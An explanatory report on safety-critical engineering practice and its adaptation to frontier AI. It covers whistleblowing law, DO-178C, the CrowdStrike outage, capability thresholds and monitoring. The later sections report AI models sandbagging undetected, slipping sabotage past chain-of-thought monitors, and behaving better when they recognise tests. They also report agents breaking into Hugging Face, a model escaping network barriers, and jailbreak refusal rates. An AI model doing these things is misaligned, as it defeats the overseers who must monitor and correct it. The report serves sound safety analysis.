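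If her manager does nothing, she can escalate to the head of safety, the release board or the directors. Escalating takes time, and she risks a reputation for bypassing her managers. EU law requires organisations with at least 50 workers to have an internal reporting channel, and gives them up to three months to respond. If the defect is real and the taxis keep running, about 0.34 extra deaths would be expected in three months, so she should ask for restrictions on the taxis while the company investigates.

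The third step is to refuse to sign. The NSPE code can require a licensed engineer to do this. The federal vehicle law protects employees who refuse to take part in something they reasonably believe breaks vehicle safety law. But unless the engineer has a veto over the release, a software company can usually ask someone else to sign.

She can also report to a regulator. The Engineering Council says reporting internally is usually the safest and most effective route, but notes that British law doesn't require workers to try it first. EU law doesn't require it either. In the United States, someone whose report about a vehicle defect leads to penalties above $1 million can receive 10% to 30% of the money. In 2021 NHTSA awarded more than $24 million to Kim Gwang-ho, a Hyundai engineer who had reported engine defects. Hyundai had fired him five years earlier, so even a successful whistleblower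 may go without a salary for a long time.

Going public has the weakest legal protection and usually the worst consequences for the engineer. EU law protects it mainly when the authorities have failed to act in time, when the danger to the public is imminent, or when a report to the authorities would probably lead to retaliation or achieve nothing. British law has similar conditions and excludes people who disclose for personal gain. The Engineering Council advises against using social media to raise a concern. An engineer at this stage needs legal advice before talking to a journalist.

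| Law | What the report can be about | Does it cover contractors? | Does it protect going to the press? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US vehicle safety law | A safety defect or a breach of federal vehicle rules | Not clearly | No |
| California's SB 53, for developers of the largest AI models | A breach of the Act, or a catastrophic risk | No | No |
| UK | A danger to anyone's health or safety, a crime or other listed wrongdoing | Some | Under strict conditions |
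| EU | A breach of EU law in listed areas, such as product and transport safety | Yes | Under strict conditions |

### Staff at AI developers

Many dangers of new AI models involve no violation of the law, so most American whistleblower protections don't cover employees of AI developers who report them. Thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind complained about this in an open letter in 2024. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

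The California Legislature's *CA SB53*, passed in 2025, partly fills the gap. It bars developers of the largest models from punishing staff for reporting a catastrophic risk, if those staff work on serious safety incidents. They can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a superior or a colleague with power to investigate. The biggest companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it, and pass the reports to directors every quarter.

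The law also makes retaliation easier to prove, which matters because employers rarely admit to it. If a company fires a safety engineer three weeks after her report, she has to show that the report probably contributed to her dismissal. The company must then show by "clear and convincing evidence", a much higher standard, that it would have fired her anyway. Sayidali and colleagues describe a safety executive whom OpenAI fired within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. OpenAI gave an unrelated reason, which she disputes, and outsiders can't easily tell who is right.

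The main weakness of SB 53 is its definition of catastrophic risk. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, and must happen in one of three ways, such as the model helping someone make a biological weapon. If a model gave bad medical advice that killed 500 people one at a time, a report about it would not qualify. British law covers a danger to even one person. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* also criticises the $10,000 fine for retaliation as very small for companies with revenue above $500 million, though employees can sue for damages too.

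A proposed federal law, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, would cover contractors and former employees too. Its sponsor, Senator Chuck Grassley, tried to speed it through the Senate in late September 2026, but it was still pending in early November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026).

### Who can be prosecuted or sued

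Prosecutors charged Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the car, with negligent homicide over Herzberg's death. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. An Arizona prosecutor had decided in 2019 that there was no basis for criminal charges against Uber. No one else was charged, including the company's engineers and managers, although the NTSB also blamed Uber's safety culture.

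Engineers have faced prosecution for deception. James Liang, a Volkswagen engineer, received 40 months in prison in 2017 for his part in its emissions fraud. McNamara and colleagues note that some Volkswagen engineers had raised objections with managers but never went to the authorities. In 2022 a jury acquitted Mark Forkner, a former Boeing pilot accused of deceiving the FAA about the 737 MAX. Judging from these few cases, an engineer seems more likely to go to prison for helping to mislead a regulator than for making an honest mistake about safety. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act will make it a crime to give regulators false safety information once the new system starts, and a named individual at the company may be liable along with the company.

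Injured people usually sue the company instead of its engineers. New EU product liability rules make this easier for products that go on the market from 9 December 2026. They treat software, including AI, as a product, except for free open-source software developed outside a business. Someone injured by a taxi must show that the taxi was defective and that the defect caused the injury, but not that anyone was careless. The manufacturer is also liable for defects it introduces through later updates.

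Under the same rules, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence and presume the product was defective if the manufacturer refuses. That evidence could include the engineer's memo about dark clothes, so company lawyers may prefer that she raise her concern by phone. She should still put it in writing, because a written warning is harder to ignore and lets her prove that she raised the concern if the company later punishes her for it.

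## Adapting the practices to everyday software development

Most software can't injure anyone directly, and its developers can often undo a bad release within minutes. A team that built a restaurant-booking app to aircraft standards would waste most of its money. But hospitals and emergency call centres also run on ordinary commercial software, whose developers may not think of it as dangerous. They can adopt some safety-critical practices without following a whole standard, and these four seem the most useful:

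| Practice | Main cost | What it catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grading components by possible harm | A short discussion, then extra work on the top grade | Dangerous parts that get too little attention | A low-grade part that can disable a high-grade one |
| Hazard analysis before coding | Weeks of engineers' time per large system | Wrong or missing requirements | Hazards nobody imagines |
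| Independent verification | A second person's time on every change | The author's mistakes | A false assumption that author and checker share |
| Staged release with automatic rollback | Delay and monitoring | Frequent, obvious failures | Rare failures, and harm that nobody can reverse |

### What the strictest level costs

DO-178C, the aircraft software standard, grades software by the harm its failure could do. The levels run from A, for failures that could destroy the aircraft, to E, for failures with no effect on safety, according to Mobility Engineering's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* (2017). Level A has 71 objectives, and someone other than the developer must verify 30 of them. Level D has 26, and two need independent verification.

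Reliable cost figures are scarce. Hilderman's *Understanding DO-178C Software Certification* (2014) says the previous edition of the standard had raised costs by 20–40%. IBM's *DO-178C compliance* gives an increase of 25–40% over projects that don't have to comply. Hilderman and IBM both sell help with compliance, and neither figure is for Level A alone. An older cost estimate published by Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, suggests a much wider gap between levels, with each developer producing 3 to 12 lines of code per day at Level A and 25 to 64 at Level D.

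At the middle of those ranges, a 100,000-line program would take about 61 developer-years at Level A and 10 at Level D. If only 5,000 of the lines could cause a disaster, building those to Level A and the rest to Level D would take about 13 developer-years.

Developers can reserve the strictest practices for dangerous code only if the rest of the code can't disable it. A hospital might grade its drug-dose calculator as high-risk and its canteen menu as low-risk, but if both run in one program, a crash in the menu also stops the calculator. The developers would have to separate them first. Grading the code may take only an afternoon, so it is probably worth doing for almost any product.

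### Hazard analysis at Google

*The Evolution of SRE at Google* (Falzone and Treynor Sloss, 2024) describes how Google uses STPA, the method for finding unsafe commands as well as broken parts. In one example, a program lowers a service's quota of computing resources when the service uses less than its quota. That command is unsafe if the new quota is below what the service needs.

Google's engineers had worked hard on the algorithm that adjusted the quotas, but they understood less about the complicated calculation of each service's usage. In 2021 the program received a usage figure that was far too low for a critical service. It delayed the resulting quota cut for several weeks so that someone could intervene, but nobody received a notification. The cut then caused a significant outage. More testing of the algorithm would not have helped, because the algorithm worked as intended.

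Falzone and Treynor Sloss report that each analysis takes weeks of engineering time and that the analyses have found hundreds of dangerous scenarios. They advocate the method, and they count scenarios rather than prevented outages. Google's engineers have since helped to teach the method at an MIT workshop, using software outages as the exercise (Thomas, Klein and Holthaus (2026), in *STPA Hazard Analysis Practice*). A small company probably can't spend weeks on every system, but it could spend a day on each of its highest-graded components. If it found a problem like Google's before coding, the fix might be one extra line in the requirements.

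### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty file to Windows computers running its Falcon software. More than 8 million of them began rebooting repeatedly, according to TechTarget's *CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*. The outage hit airlines, banks and health care (Cybersecurity Help's *CrowdStrike publishes final root cause analysis of Falcon Sensor outages*). Some hospitals postponed operations, and emergency call centres in several American states lost service. CrowdStrike's *Remediation and Guidance Hub* (2024) reported that more than 97% of its Windows installations were back online by 24 July.

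CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to a mismatch between Falcon's code and the file's rules for spotting suspicious behaviour. Rules of this type had 21 fields, but the code supplied only 20 values to compare them with. The mismatch had existed since February but did no harm at first, because the tests and all the earlier rules accepted any value in field 21, so Falcon never tried to read the missing one. One of the July rules required a specific value in that field, and Falcon read past the end of its list. This crashed Windows because part of Falcon runs in the core of the operating system, where an error can crash the whole computer.

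An automatic checker had approved the file, but it could not catch this mistake because it was also written on the assumption that Falcon would supply 21 values. CrowdStrike had stress-tested only the first rule of this type. Running the new file on a single test computer would probably have revealed the fault within minutes.

Falcon's main releases also go through Microsoft's certification tests, with whichever rule files are current at the time. Later files could change how the certified software behaved without going through those tests. CrowdStrike stresses that the file was configuration data and not code. In aviation that would have made little difference, because DO-178C requires developers to verify configuration data too. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) lets a company keep an older process for such data only if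 the FAA has already accepted that process on another project. Verifying configuration data is the norm that would most likely have stopped the file. Any company can adopt it fairly cheaply by testing data files that can crash the system as strictly as the code.

CrowdStrike has made these changes, among others:

- Its build tools check that the number of fields matches the number of values.
- Falcon no longer reads past the end of the list.
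- Tests put a specific value in every field, and every new rule gets tested.
- New rules go to a small group of computers first, then to wider groups if nothing goes wrong.
- Customers can choose when and where to install them.
- Two outside firms are reviewing the code, and there is a separate review of the whole quality process.

If CrowdStrike had sent the file to 1% of those computers first, about 80,000 would have crashed instead of more than 8 million. Automatic rollback would have helped less, because a computer that keeps rebooting often can't download a correction. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but staff still had to repair many computers by hand.

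Staged release makes customers of security software wait longer for protection against new attacks, though an hour's delay still seems minor compared with this outage. It can also miss rare faults. A fault that crashes one computer in 100,000 has only about a 1% chance of appearing in a first group of 1,000, and would then crash about 80 of the 8 million computers.

### Fast releases and slow approval

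Many software teams release new versions every day and tolerate some faults because each change is small and easy to reverse. Safety approval, however, normally covers one fixed version. When developers modify approved aircraft software, the FAA expects them to work out what the change could affect and what they must verify again.

A team can still build and test in two-week cycles, as long as the evidence is complete before the software flies. *A Practical Implementation of Customized Scrum-Based Agile Framework in Aerospace Software Development* (2025) describes the standard as flexible about methods but strict about evidence for every objective.

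Another compromise is the incremental safety case, in which developers recheck only the claims that a release affects. If reviewing all 40 claims in a case takes 20 days and a release affects four of them, rechecking takes two days. Identifying those four is difficult because a change can break an older feature, as happened when a software change caused Waymo's cars to begin passing stopped school buses.

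### Error budgets

Companies that run online services often use an error budget, which Google's *Increasing Business Value with Better IT Operations* presents as a way to balance reliability with new features. A team that promises 99.9% availability allows itself 43 minutes of downtime in a 30-day month. It can release quickly and take some risks until those minutes run out, and then it stops releasing features and works on reliability.

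The taxi company could not treat 0.3 deaths a year as a budget in the same way. Downtime slightly inconveniences many users, and the company can refund them, but a death falls entirely on one person and nobody can reverse it. Under ALARP, the company would also have to keep making reasonably practicable improvements no matter how far below the limit it was.

An unused budget would also be weak evidence of safety, because even a fleet twice as dangerous as human drivers would probably go a year without a death. A team that approved a riskier release because it had seen no deaths by December might already be running such a fleet.

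Falzone and Treynor Sloss write that some losses, such as privacy breaches and lost data, need "error budgets of zero". No taxi fleet can promise zero deaths, so for deaths a zero budget works better as a rule that nobody may trade safety for a faster schedule. The company can still set budgets for leading indicators, such as a limit of 60 hard brakes for pedestrians a month. It stops releases if the fleet exceeds that limit, but a month with 40 doesn't entitle the team to 20 more.

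### An AI agent that writes code for robots

*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical company called RobotCorp, whose robots work beside people in factories and laboratories. Its chief executive wants an AI agent based on Google's Gemini 2.5 to write product code. RobotCorp already has a safety case for code that people write. Its safety team must consider the risks the agent adds, including ordinary mistakes and scheming (secretly working against the company's intentions).

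Barrett and colleagues worry that AI can now produce a convincing safety case that nobody at the company understands. They argue that whoever makes the decision must understand four things:

- the argument and evidence that the system is safe;
- the system itself and its surroundings;
- the decision, including what follows if it is wrong;
- why this is the right decision to be making, compared with the alternatives.

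The decision-maker then writes a personal statement claiming to understand enough to decide. To support the claim, they take tests, such as explaining the argument in their own words, predicting what would happen if some evidence turned out to be weaker, or finding the flaw in a plausible AI-written answer. In the statement, they also list what they don't understand and say whether the decision depends on it. An executive may rely on a specialist's judgement, but has to say why that trust is justified.

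Four researchers tried the method for 12 weeks by playing the roles of safety expert and decision-maker, with support from a team leader and the method's developer. They first looked at a safety case in which Google DeepMind argued that its model could not cause severe harm by scheming. The safety case didn't transfer to RobotCorp because it had unresolved defeaters and relied on oversight inside Google, which a customer doesn't get with the model. Barrett and colleagues also defined "severe harm" as more than $1 billion, while RobotCorp's limit was $10 million.

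The team narrowed the plan from general use across the company to writing product code, and added controls to monitor the code and limit the damage from anything harmful that got through. The team still could not justify deployment, so it changed the decision to whether RobotCorp should invest in developing the controls and gathering evidence. Its draft safety case would cover three months, and a new version of the model would not be allowed to add code until someone had revalidated it.

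Writing the personal statements made team members admit gaps in their understanding, even though they had built the case themselves. Nobody took the tests, so the trial can't show whether the tests distinguish people who understand a system from people who only sound as if they do. The team also had no evidence that the new controls would work, and no comparison group used an ordinary safety case. The method seems useful for finding weak points early, but it is unknown whether it leads to safer decisions.

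### Whether reviewers keep up with AI

RobotCorp's plan would depend partly on people checking the agent's code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a business software company that wanted to double its output with AI.

| | Before the target | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Code changes per developer per month | 21 | 44 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
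| Changes with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The total number of changes grew 3.1 times, so the number that no person reviewed grew roughly ninefold. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed about the same, which is reassuring for the company, but He and colleagues warn that this measure misses defects and incidents. A rare, deadly fault might not show up in the reversal rate for years.

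Human review has declined unevenly. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public AI code from 224 organisations. People reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, the same share as before coding agents arrived. Among developers who run many agents at once, the rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%.

*The End of Code Review* (2026) concludes that companies should stop relying on people to review AI-written code, because people tend to approve whatever looks right and passes its tests. It argues that coding agents now review at least as well. The figures from He and colleagues somewhat support the claim about human reviewers, but they don't show that AI reviewers catch dangerous faults. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (2026) offers more encouraging evidence about the code itself. It found warning signs of security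 problems no more often in agents' changes than in people's. But it covers popular public projects, where people may give agents the simpler tasks.

An AI reviewer may also miss the same errors as the AI that wrote the code, just as CrowdStrike's checker relied on the same false assumption as its developers. Dykstra (2026) adds in *Accountable partial understanding* that a colleague who approves a change can answer questions and take responsibility, but when an agent approves it, nobody is responsible unless the company assigns someone.

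Zinovyeva, Taleb and colleagues (2026) describe a coding assistant for safety-critical car software that lets developers run the checks themselves in *Generation and Verification*. They argue that the model that wrote the code is badly placed to judge whether it needs checking. In a two-week pilot, nine developers at the car parts maker AUMOVIO used checking more than any other function. The assistant's C code broke fewer of the automatic rules than the engineers' code, but Zinovyeva and colleagues attribute this to what the rules reward, not to better code.

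### Qualifying an AI coding tool

Aviation already has rules for tools that write or check software. Under the Forum for Aeronautical Software's *Tool Qualification Impacts* (2020), developers don't have to qualify a tool if they verify its output independently. Otherwise they must show the tool itself is trustworthy. A tool that writes unchecked Level A code has to meet 76 objectives. Most tools only check software and can't add errors to it, and these usually have to meet 14.

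An AI agent would struggle to meet the 76 qualification requirements. Trail of Bits' *Can chatbots craft correct code?* (2025) points out that the same request can produce different code each time, and that model updates change the results. *ESBMC* (2026), a survey of a conventional program-checking tool, notes that even this tool may need to be qualified again after each release that changes its capabilities. ELISA (2026), a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems, concludes that a person must stay involved until the qualification standard changes.

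A company can let AI write aircraft software today, but it can't cut back on verification, so the savings are limited. If writing the code takes a fifth of the effort at Level A, an AI that did it instantly would raise output from about 7.5 lines per developer per day to 9.4.

Using AI as an extra checker is easier, because it needs no qualification if people still do all the required checks themselves. An aircraft maker would first have to qualify the AI if its approval replaced some of those checks, as AI review partly replaced human review at the company that He and colleagues studied.

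## Adapting the practices to general-purpose AI

The taxi company's engineers can't foresee every cause of a crash, but they know that a taxi carries passengers on certain streets and might hit someone. A general-purpose AI model may write a wedding speech for one user and look for flaws in a bank's software for the next, and some users want it to do harm. Each of the main safety-critical practices relies on assumptions that don't hold for such a model, so AI developers have replaced it with something else.

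| Practice | Assumption that fails | What developers use instead |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on acceptable risk | The worst outcome has a known size, and an existing system offers a comparison | Thresholds for what a model can do |
| Hazard analysis | The system has a bounded operating domain, and nobody is trying to cause the accident | Threat models, and testers who play the attacker |
| Integrity levels | Engineers can grade and build each function separately | Safeguards for the whole model, and limits on who may use it |
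| Statistical evidence | Developers have a failure record, and the system behaves in tests as it does in use | Tests that try to draw out the worst behaviour |
| Safety case | Engineers can explain why the design is safe | Arguments that rely mostly on tests and safeguards |
| Staged release | The first users resemble the later ones, and no harm comes before release | Stages that begin during training |
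| Monitoring in service | The system can't hide its faults | AI monitors that read the model's reasoning and actions |

### How the laboratories' thresholds work

Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI tracks three kinds of capability, each with a High and a Critical threshold: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. In cybersecurity, a model reaches the High threshold if it can, for instance, automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets. It reaches the Critical threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal.

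OpenAI must have strong safeguards in place before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it must also have them in place during development, even if it never plans to release the model. Until OpenAI has specified which safeguards would be good enough at the Critical level, it must "halt further development".

OpenAI's procedure resembles Waymo's. Staff run automated tests, compare the results with scores they set in advance, and report them to the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of leaders from different parts of the company. The panel judges whether the model has crossed a threshold and whether the safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI's leadership can accept or reject the panel's advice, and a committee of the board oversees the decision. Outside experts may take part only as advisers.

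Google DeepMind's framework uses "Critical Capability Levels" in much the same way. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a promise to pause training if safeguards fell behind the models' capabilities. Anthropic dropped that promise in February 2026, arguing that it would do little good if one company paused while less careful rivals continued.

OpenAI may also adjust its own requirements if it can confirm that a rival has released a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. It must disclose the change publicly, stay more protective than the rival, and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. One careless company can therefore lower the standard for the others, which is almost the reverse of GAMAB, the French railway rule that a new system must be at least as safe overall as comparable existing ones.

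The laboratories also want flexible thresholds because the science keeps changing. OpenAI treats every test result as a lower bound, since better tools may later draw more capability out of the same model, and it decides on all the evidence instead of a single score. Changing science is a good reason to keep revising the tests, but OpenAI also leaves open how much risk is acceptable, which is harder to justify. It requires safeguards to "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, meaning thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but sets no numerical limit on how likely such harm may be.

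### A threshold compared with a limit on expected harm

A capability threshold covers only one of the factors that determine harm. Suppose a developer has two models and sets its threshold at the ability to break into a well-defended hospital network in half of all attempts. All the numbers here are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts that would succeed without safeguards | Half | 1 in 20 |
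| Crosses the threshold? | Yes | No |
| People with access | 1,000, after vetting | 100 million |
| Attackers among them | 1 | 1,000 |
| Attempts a year, at 10 per attacker | 10 | 10,000 |
| Attempts that get past the safeguards, at 1 in 10 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Successful attacks a year | 0.5 | 50 |
| Expected deaths a year, at 0.1 per successful attack | 0.05 | 5 |

Model B would cause a hundred times as many deaths as Model A, yet only Model A triggers the extra safeguards. A limit of one expected death a year would instead allow Model A and block Model B.

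The laboratories can reply that such a limit would be impossible to apply. If the number of attackers and the deaths per attack could each be ten times higher or lower than estimated, Model B's total could be anywhere from 0.05 to 500. The range would be even wider for a biological weapon, because OpenAI's worst case is millions of deaths. By contrast, testers can at least measure whether a model breaks into a network.

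Campos, Papadatos and colleagues propose a way to use both in *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025). The developer first states how much risk it will tolerate, then works out how strong the safeguards must be at each level of capability to keep the risk within that limit. For Model B, a limit of one death a year means the safeguards must stop 98% of attempts instead of 90%. By the rule of three, testers can check this with about 150 attempts, if none gets through. If there were ten times as many attackers, the safeguards would have to stop 99.8%, and the test would need 1,500 attempts.

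The 98% figure is only as reliable as the guesses behind it. But the developer has to write those guesses down, so a critic who thinks there are more attackers can calculate how much stronger the safeguards should be. That calculation isn't possible with a phrase like "sufficiently minimize". Campos and colleagues also want developers to do most of this work before the final training run, when changing course is easier.

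### Hazards that people look for

Carmakers' exposure scores mean little for deliberate misuse of a model. People step out in front of taxis about as often from one year to the next, and nobody is trying to make it happen more. But attackers search for a model's weaknesses, and once one of them finds a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that gets around the model's refusals), others can copy it.

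The same problem affects measured failure rates, because a rate per request can be misleading when attackers can keep trying. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests on a set of jailbreak tests for cyberattacks, against 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If each try were independent, someone who tried ten times would have a 59% chance of getting at least one answer from Astra. That isn't the chance of a successful attack, because OpenAI has other safeguards, such as filters and account bans.

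Developers also have to consider uses they never intended. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that methods for anticipating misuse remain immature and that most organisations don't systematically list misuse scenarios. OpenAI deliberately keeps its list short. It tracks a danger only if there is a plausible route to severe harm, the harm would be new and either immediate or impossible to undo, and the company can measure the capability behind it. The last condition would be strange in a HAZOP, where an engineer who found a plausible way for a taxi to kill people would keep it on the list even if nobody had a test for it. OpenAI puts some of the dangers it leaves off its list in a separate research category, where they can lead to extra precautions.

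Integrity levels don't work for general-purpose AI because a model has no separate parts to grade. A hospital can run its dose calculator separately from its canteen menu software, but the same neural network writes both wedding speeches and code for cyberattacks. OpenAI grades the whole model and varies what each user can do with it. It planned to offer Astra's advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers first, then to more defenders through its Daybreak Blue programme. Accounts that seem risky get more refusals.

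In 2023, the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf proposed instead defining an operating domain for each use of a general model. This seems right for many customers. A clinic that uses a model only to summarise letters can list what might go wrong, cut off the model's internet access and have a person check the doses. Most of the established practices then work for the clinic's system, but not for the model itself. The company that sells the model to everyone still has no defined operating domain for it.

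### Tests that a model may recognise

A language model can sometimes detect that it is being tested, and it may behave better when it does, whereas a driverless taxi can't distinguish a test dummy from a pedestrian. Suppose developers run 300 tests and see no misbehaviour. By the rule of three, they can be 95% confident that the model would misbehave in at most 1% of such situations. But if the model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well in those, only the other 30 results are informative, and the bound rises to 10%.

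Astra's behavior depended heavily on the setting in two sets of tests. In OpenAI's "honeypot" test, a model given a very hard task could break into surrounding systems instead of solving it. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of the tests, and Astra never did. But the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) ran simulations in which Astra made unsanctioned attacks on the software supply chain, the shared code that other programs depend on. AISI reported on 28 September 2026 that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models.

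Both results can be true because the tests created different incentives to misbehave. Neither shows how often misbehaviour occurs in ordinary use. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning to it that the absence of observed failures "does not establish reliability across settings". OpenAI has better evidence for comparing Astra with Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra's behaviour raised about half as many serious flags as Sol's. This is useful evidence that Astra is safer than Sol, but it doesn't show that Astra is safe enough.

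### Releasing in stages and watching for trouble

Staged release works fairly well against accidental faults in a model that runs on the developer's own computers, but badly against misuse. A small first group of users is unlikely to include attackers, just as it is unlikely to reveal rare software faults, so a trial without incidents is weak evidence of safety. And if the developer publishes the model's weights, the learned numbers it runs on, anyone can keep a copy, so the model can't be withdrawn.

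A model can also cause harm before its release. In July 2026, during a cybersecurity test, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages (research, use by employees and public release), with a safety review before a model moves to the next. Since the incident, OpenAI has moved the start of the first stage back to training. Models in training now have no live internet access, and OpenAI uses other models to attack the barriers around them.

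While a model runs, automatic monitors check its actions and its "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that in August the company estimated that monitoring used roughly 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. The company aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, staff had another 30 minutes to show that an alert was false, and if they couldn't, they were expected to pause the work. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that by November the company could halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order to stop.

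Responding within an hour may be fast enough to stop a large attack, since the quickest run in AISI's hardest network test took five hours and 18 minutes. An attack on a smaller target could succeed sooner, and being able to stop within 35 seconds helps only after someone has decided to do so.

A more serious weakness is that the monitors depend on what the model writes, which the model can control in a way that a taxi can't control its logs. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to put incriminating information there. When testers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could underperform on purpose without being detected, and it sometimes got sabotage past them. OpenAI points out that Astra did this mostly under instruction. Even so, a leading indicator is a poor basis for deciding when to stop if it becomes less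 reliable as the system becomes more capable.

### The "Critical" rating for GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI had to apply its strictest rule for the first time in August 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| July | OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI then pauses some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | OpenAI announces that it can't rule out a Critical cyber rating for Astra, and pauses work on it that doesn't meet stricter controls |
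| 18 August | OpenAI says its largest planned training run is still on hold |
| 28 August | The large run restarts |
| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and judges its safeguards sufficient |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases Astra |
| 20 September | Another model in training gets past its network barriers to the internet. OpenAI stops training and testing its most capable models for 11 days |
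| 18 November | OpenAI says it has introduced safety cases and held back GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 1 December | AISI reports that two Astra models beat its hardest network test |

The threshold clearly had some effect. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes how the company acted on a suspicion before it had proof. It isolated the model, encrypted its weights, monitored everything it did with tools and limited who could use its cyber abilities. Acting on suspicion puts the burden of proof on the developer, as Sachs recommends, and in this case it delayed valuable work.

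It is harder to say whether OpenAI obeyed its own rule. The framework required it to halt development until it had specified safeguards for a Critical model. OpenAI paused some work, continued some on a smaller scale and decided on the safeguards during that work. In 2025 it had expected to update the framework before any model became Critical, but OpenAI was still rewriting the framework eleven days after the first warning, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Unlike Waymo, which sets its targets beforehand, OpenAI set its detailed requirements after it had the model, so an outsider can't tell whether Astra met a demanding standard.

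The incident on 20 September also tested one of the claims OpenAI relied on. The company had rebuilt its research systems after the Hugging Face break-in, and within about two months a model found a gap in how those systems handled internet addresses. In safety-case terms, this was a confirmed defeater, and stopping for 11 days was a reasonable response.

AISI's December result strengthens the case for the rating itself. Its Zero Energy test simulates the network of a company that does secret commercial research. The designers hardened the network and did not plant any vulnerabilities. CursDeGuvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that it completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. With 95% confidence, GPT-6.2 Astra's chance of success on that network is at least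 78%. The median run cost $168.

All 12 runs attacked the same network, which was easier than a real one in some ways. According to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026), no human defenders were watching, one important Windows protection was off, and a setup error gave the models a better starting point than AISI intended. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But AISI expects the models to be capable of more than it observed, and called its findings "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*.

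A test by the security company Irregular was less clear-cut. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 39% of Irregular's Hard challenges, up from 17% for Sol, but neither model solved any at the top level, Elite. People could reasonably disagree about whether that amounts to defeating "many hardened real-world critical systems". But OpenAI's own experts had seen Astra break out of a hardened browser and take full control of a hardened operating system, so wrongly rating it Critical seems safer than wrongly rating it lower.

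AISI tested Astra with its safeguards switched off, so the results measure what the model could do, like the top row of the table for Models A and B. The results don't show how much harm the public version will cause, because that also depends on who uses it and how often the safeguards fail. Under a limit on expected harm, OpenAI would have had to estimate that harm before 3 September.

### Safety cases for AI models

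Safety engineers disagree with many AI researchers about what a safety case is. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reviews the safety cases that researchers have drafted for AI models and finds that the researchers use the name and the diagrams but leave out much of the method. In industries such as nuclear power, engineers start the safety case when they start the design and update it until they scrap the system. AI researchers mostly use theirs to assess whether a finished model is safe to release.

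Feakins and colleagues compare this with jet engines. Airlines trust an engine because of careful decisions throughout its design, and testing is only one of many steps. The AI drafts tend to argue that a model is safe because testers could not find a problem. One draft claims that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack and cites evidence, but doesn't argue why that evidence is enough. That gap would let a problem like the wartime bullet holes go unnoticed.

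A case that covered a model's whole life would include decisions about training. Developers might remove dangerous biology from the training data, or ask whether a more capable design is worth having if its reasoning is harder to read. OpenAI's reviews at each stage move toward this. Before training starts, while they can still choose another design, developers should use such a case to consider problems like the decline in how well monitors can follow Astra.

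Feakins and colleagues also think an organisation's culture matters more as systems become more powerful and harder to understand. They object to what they read as a suggestion by Hilton and colleagues that arguments about culture matter only for less capable systems. The history of Challenger, the Nimrod and Uber's test programme supports Feakins and colleagues' view.

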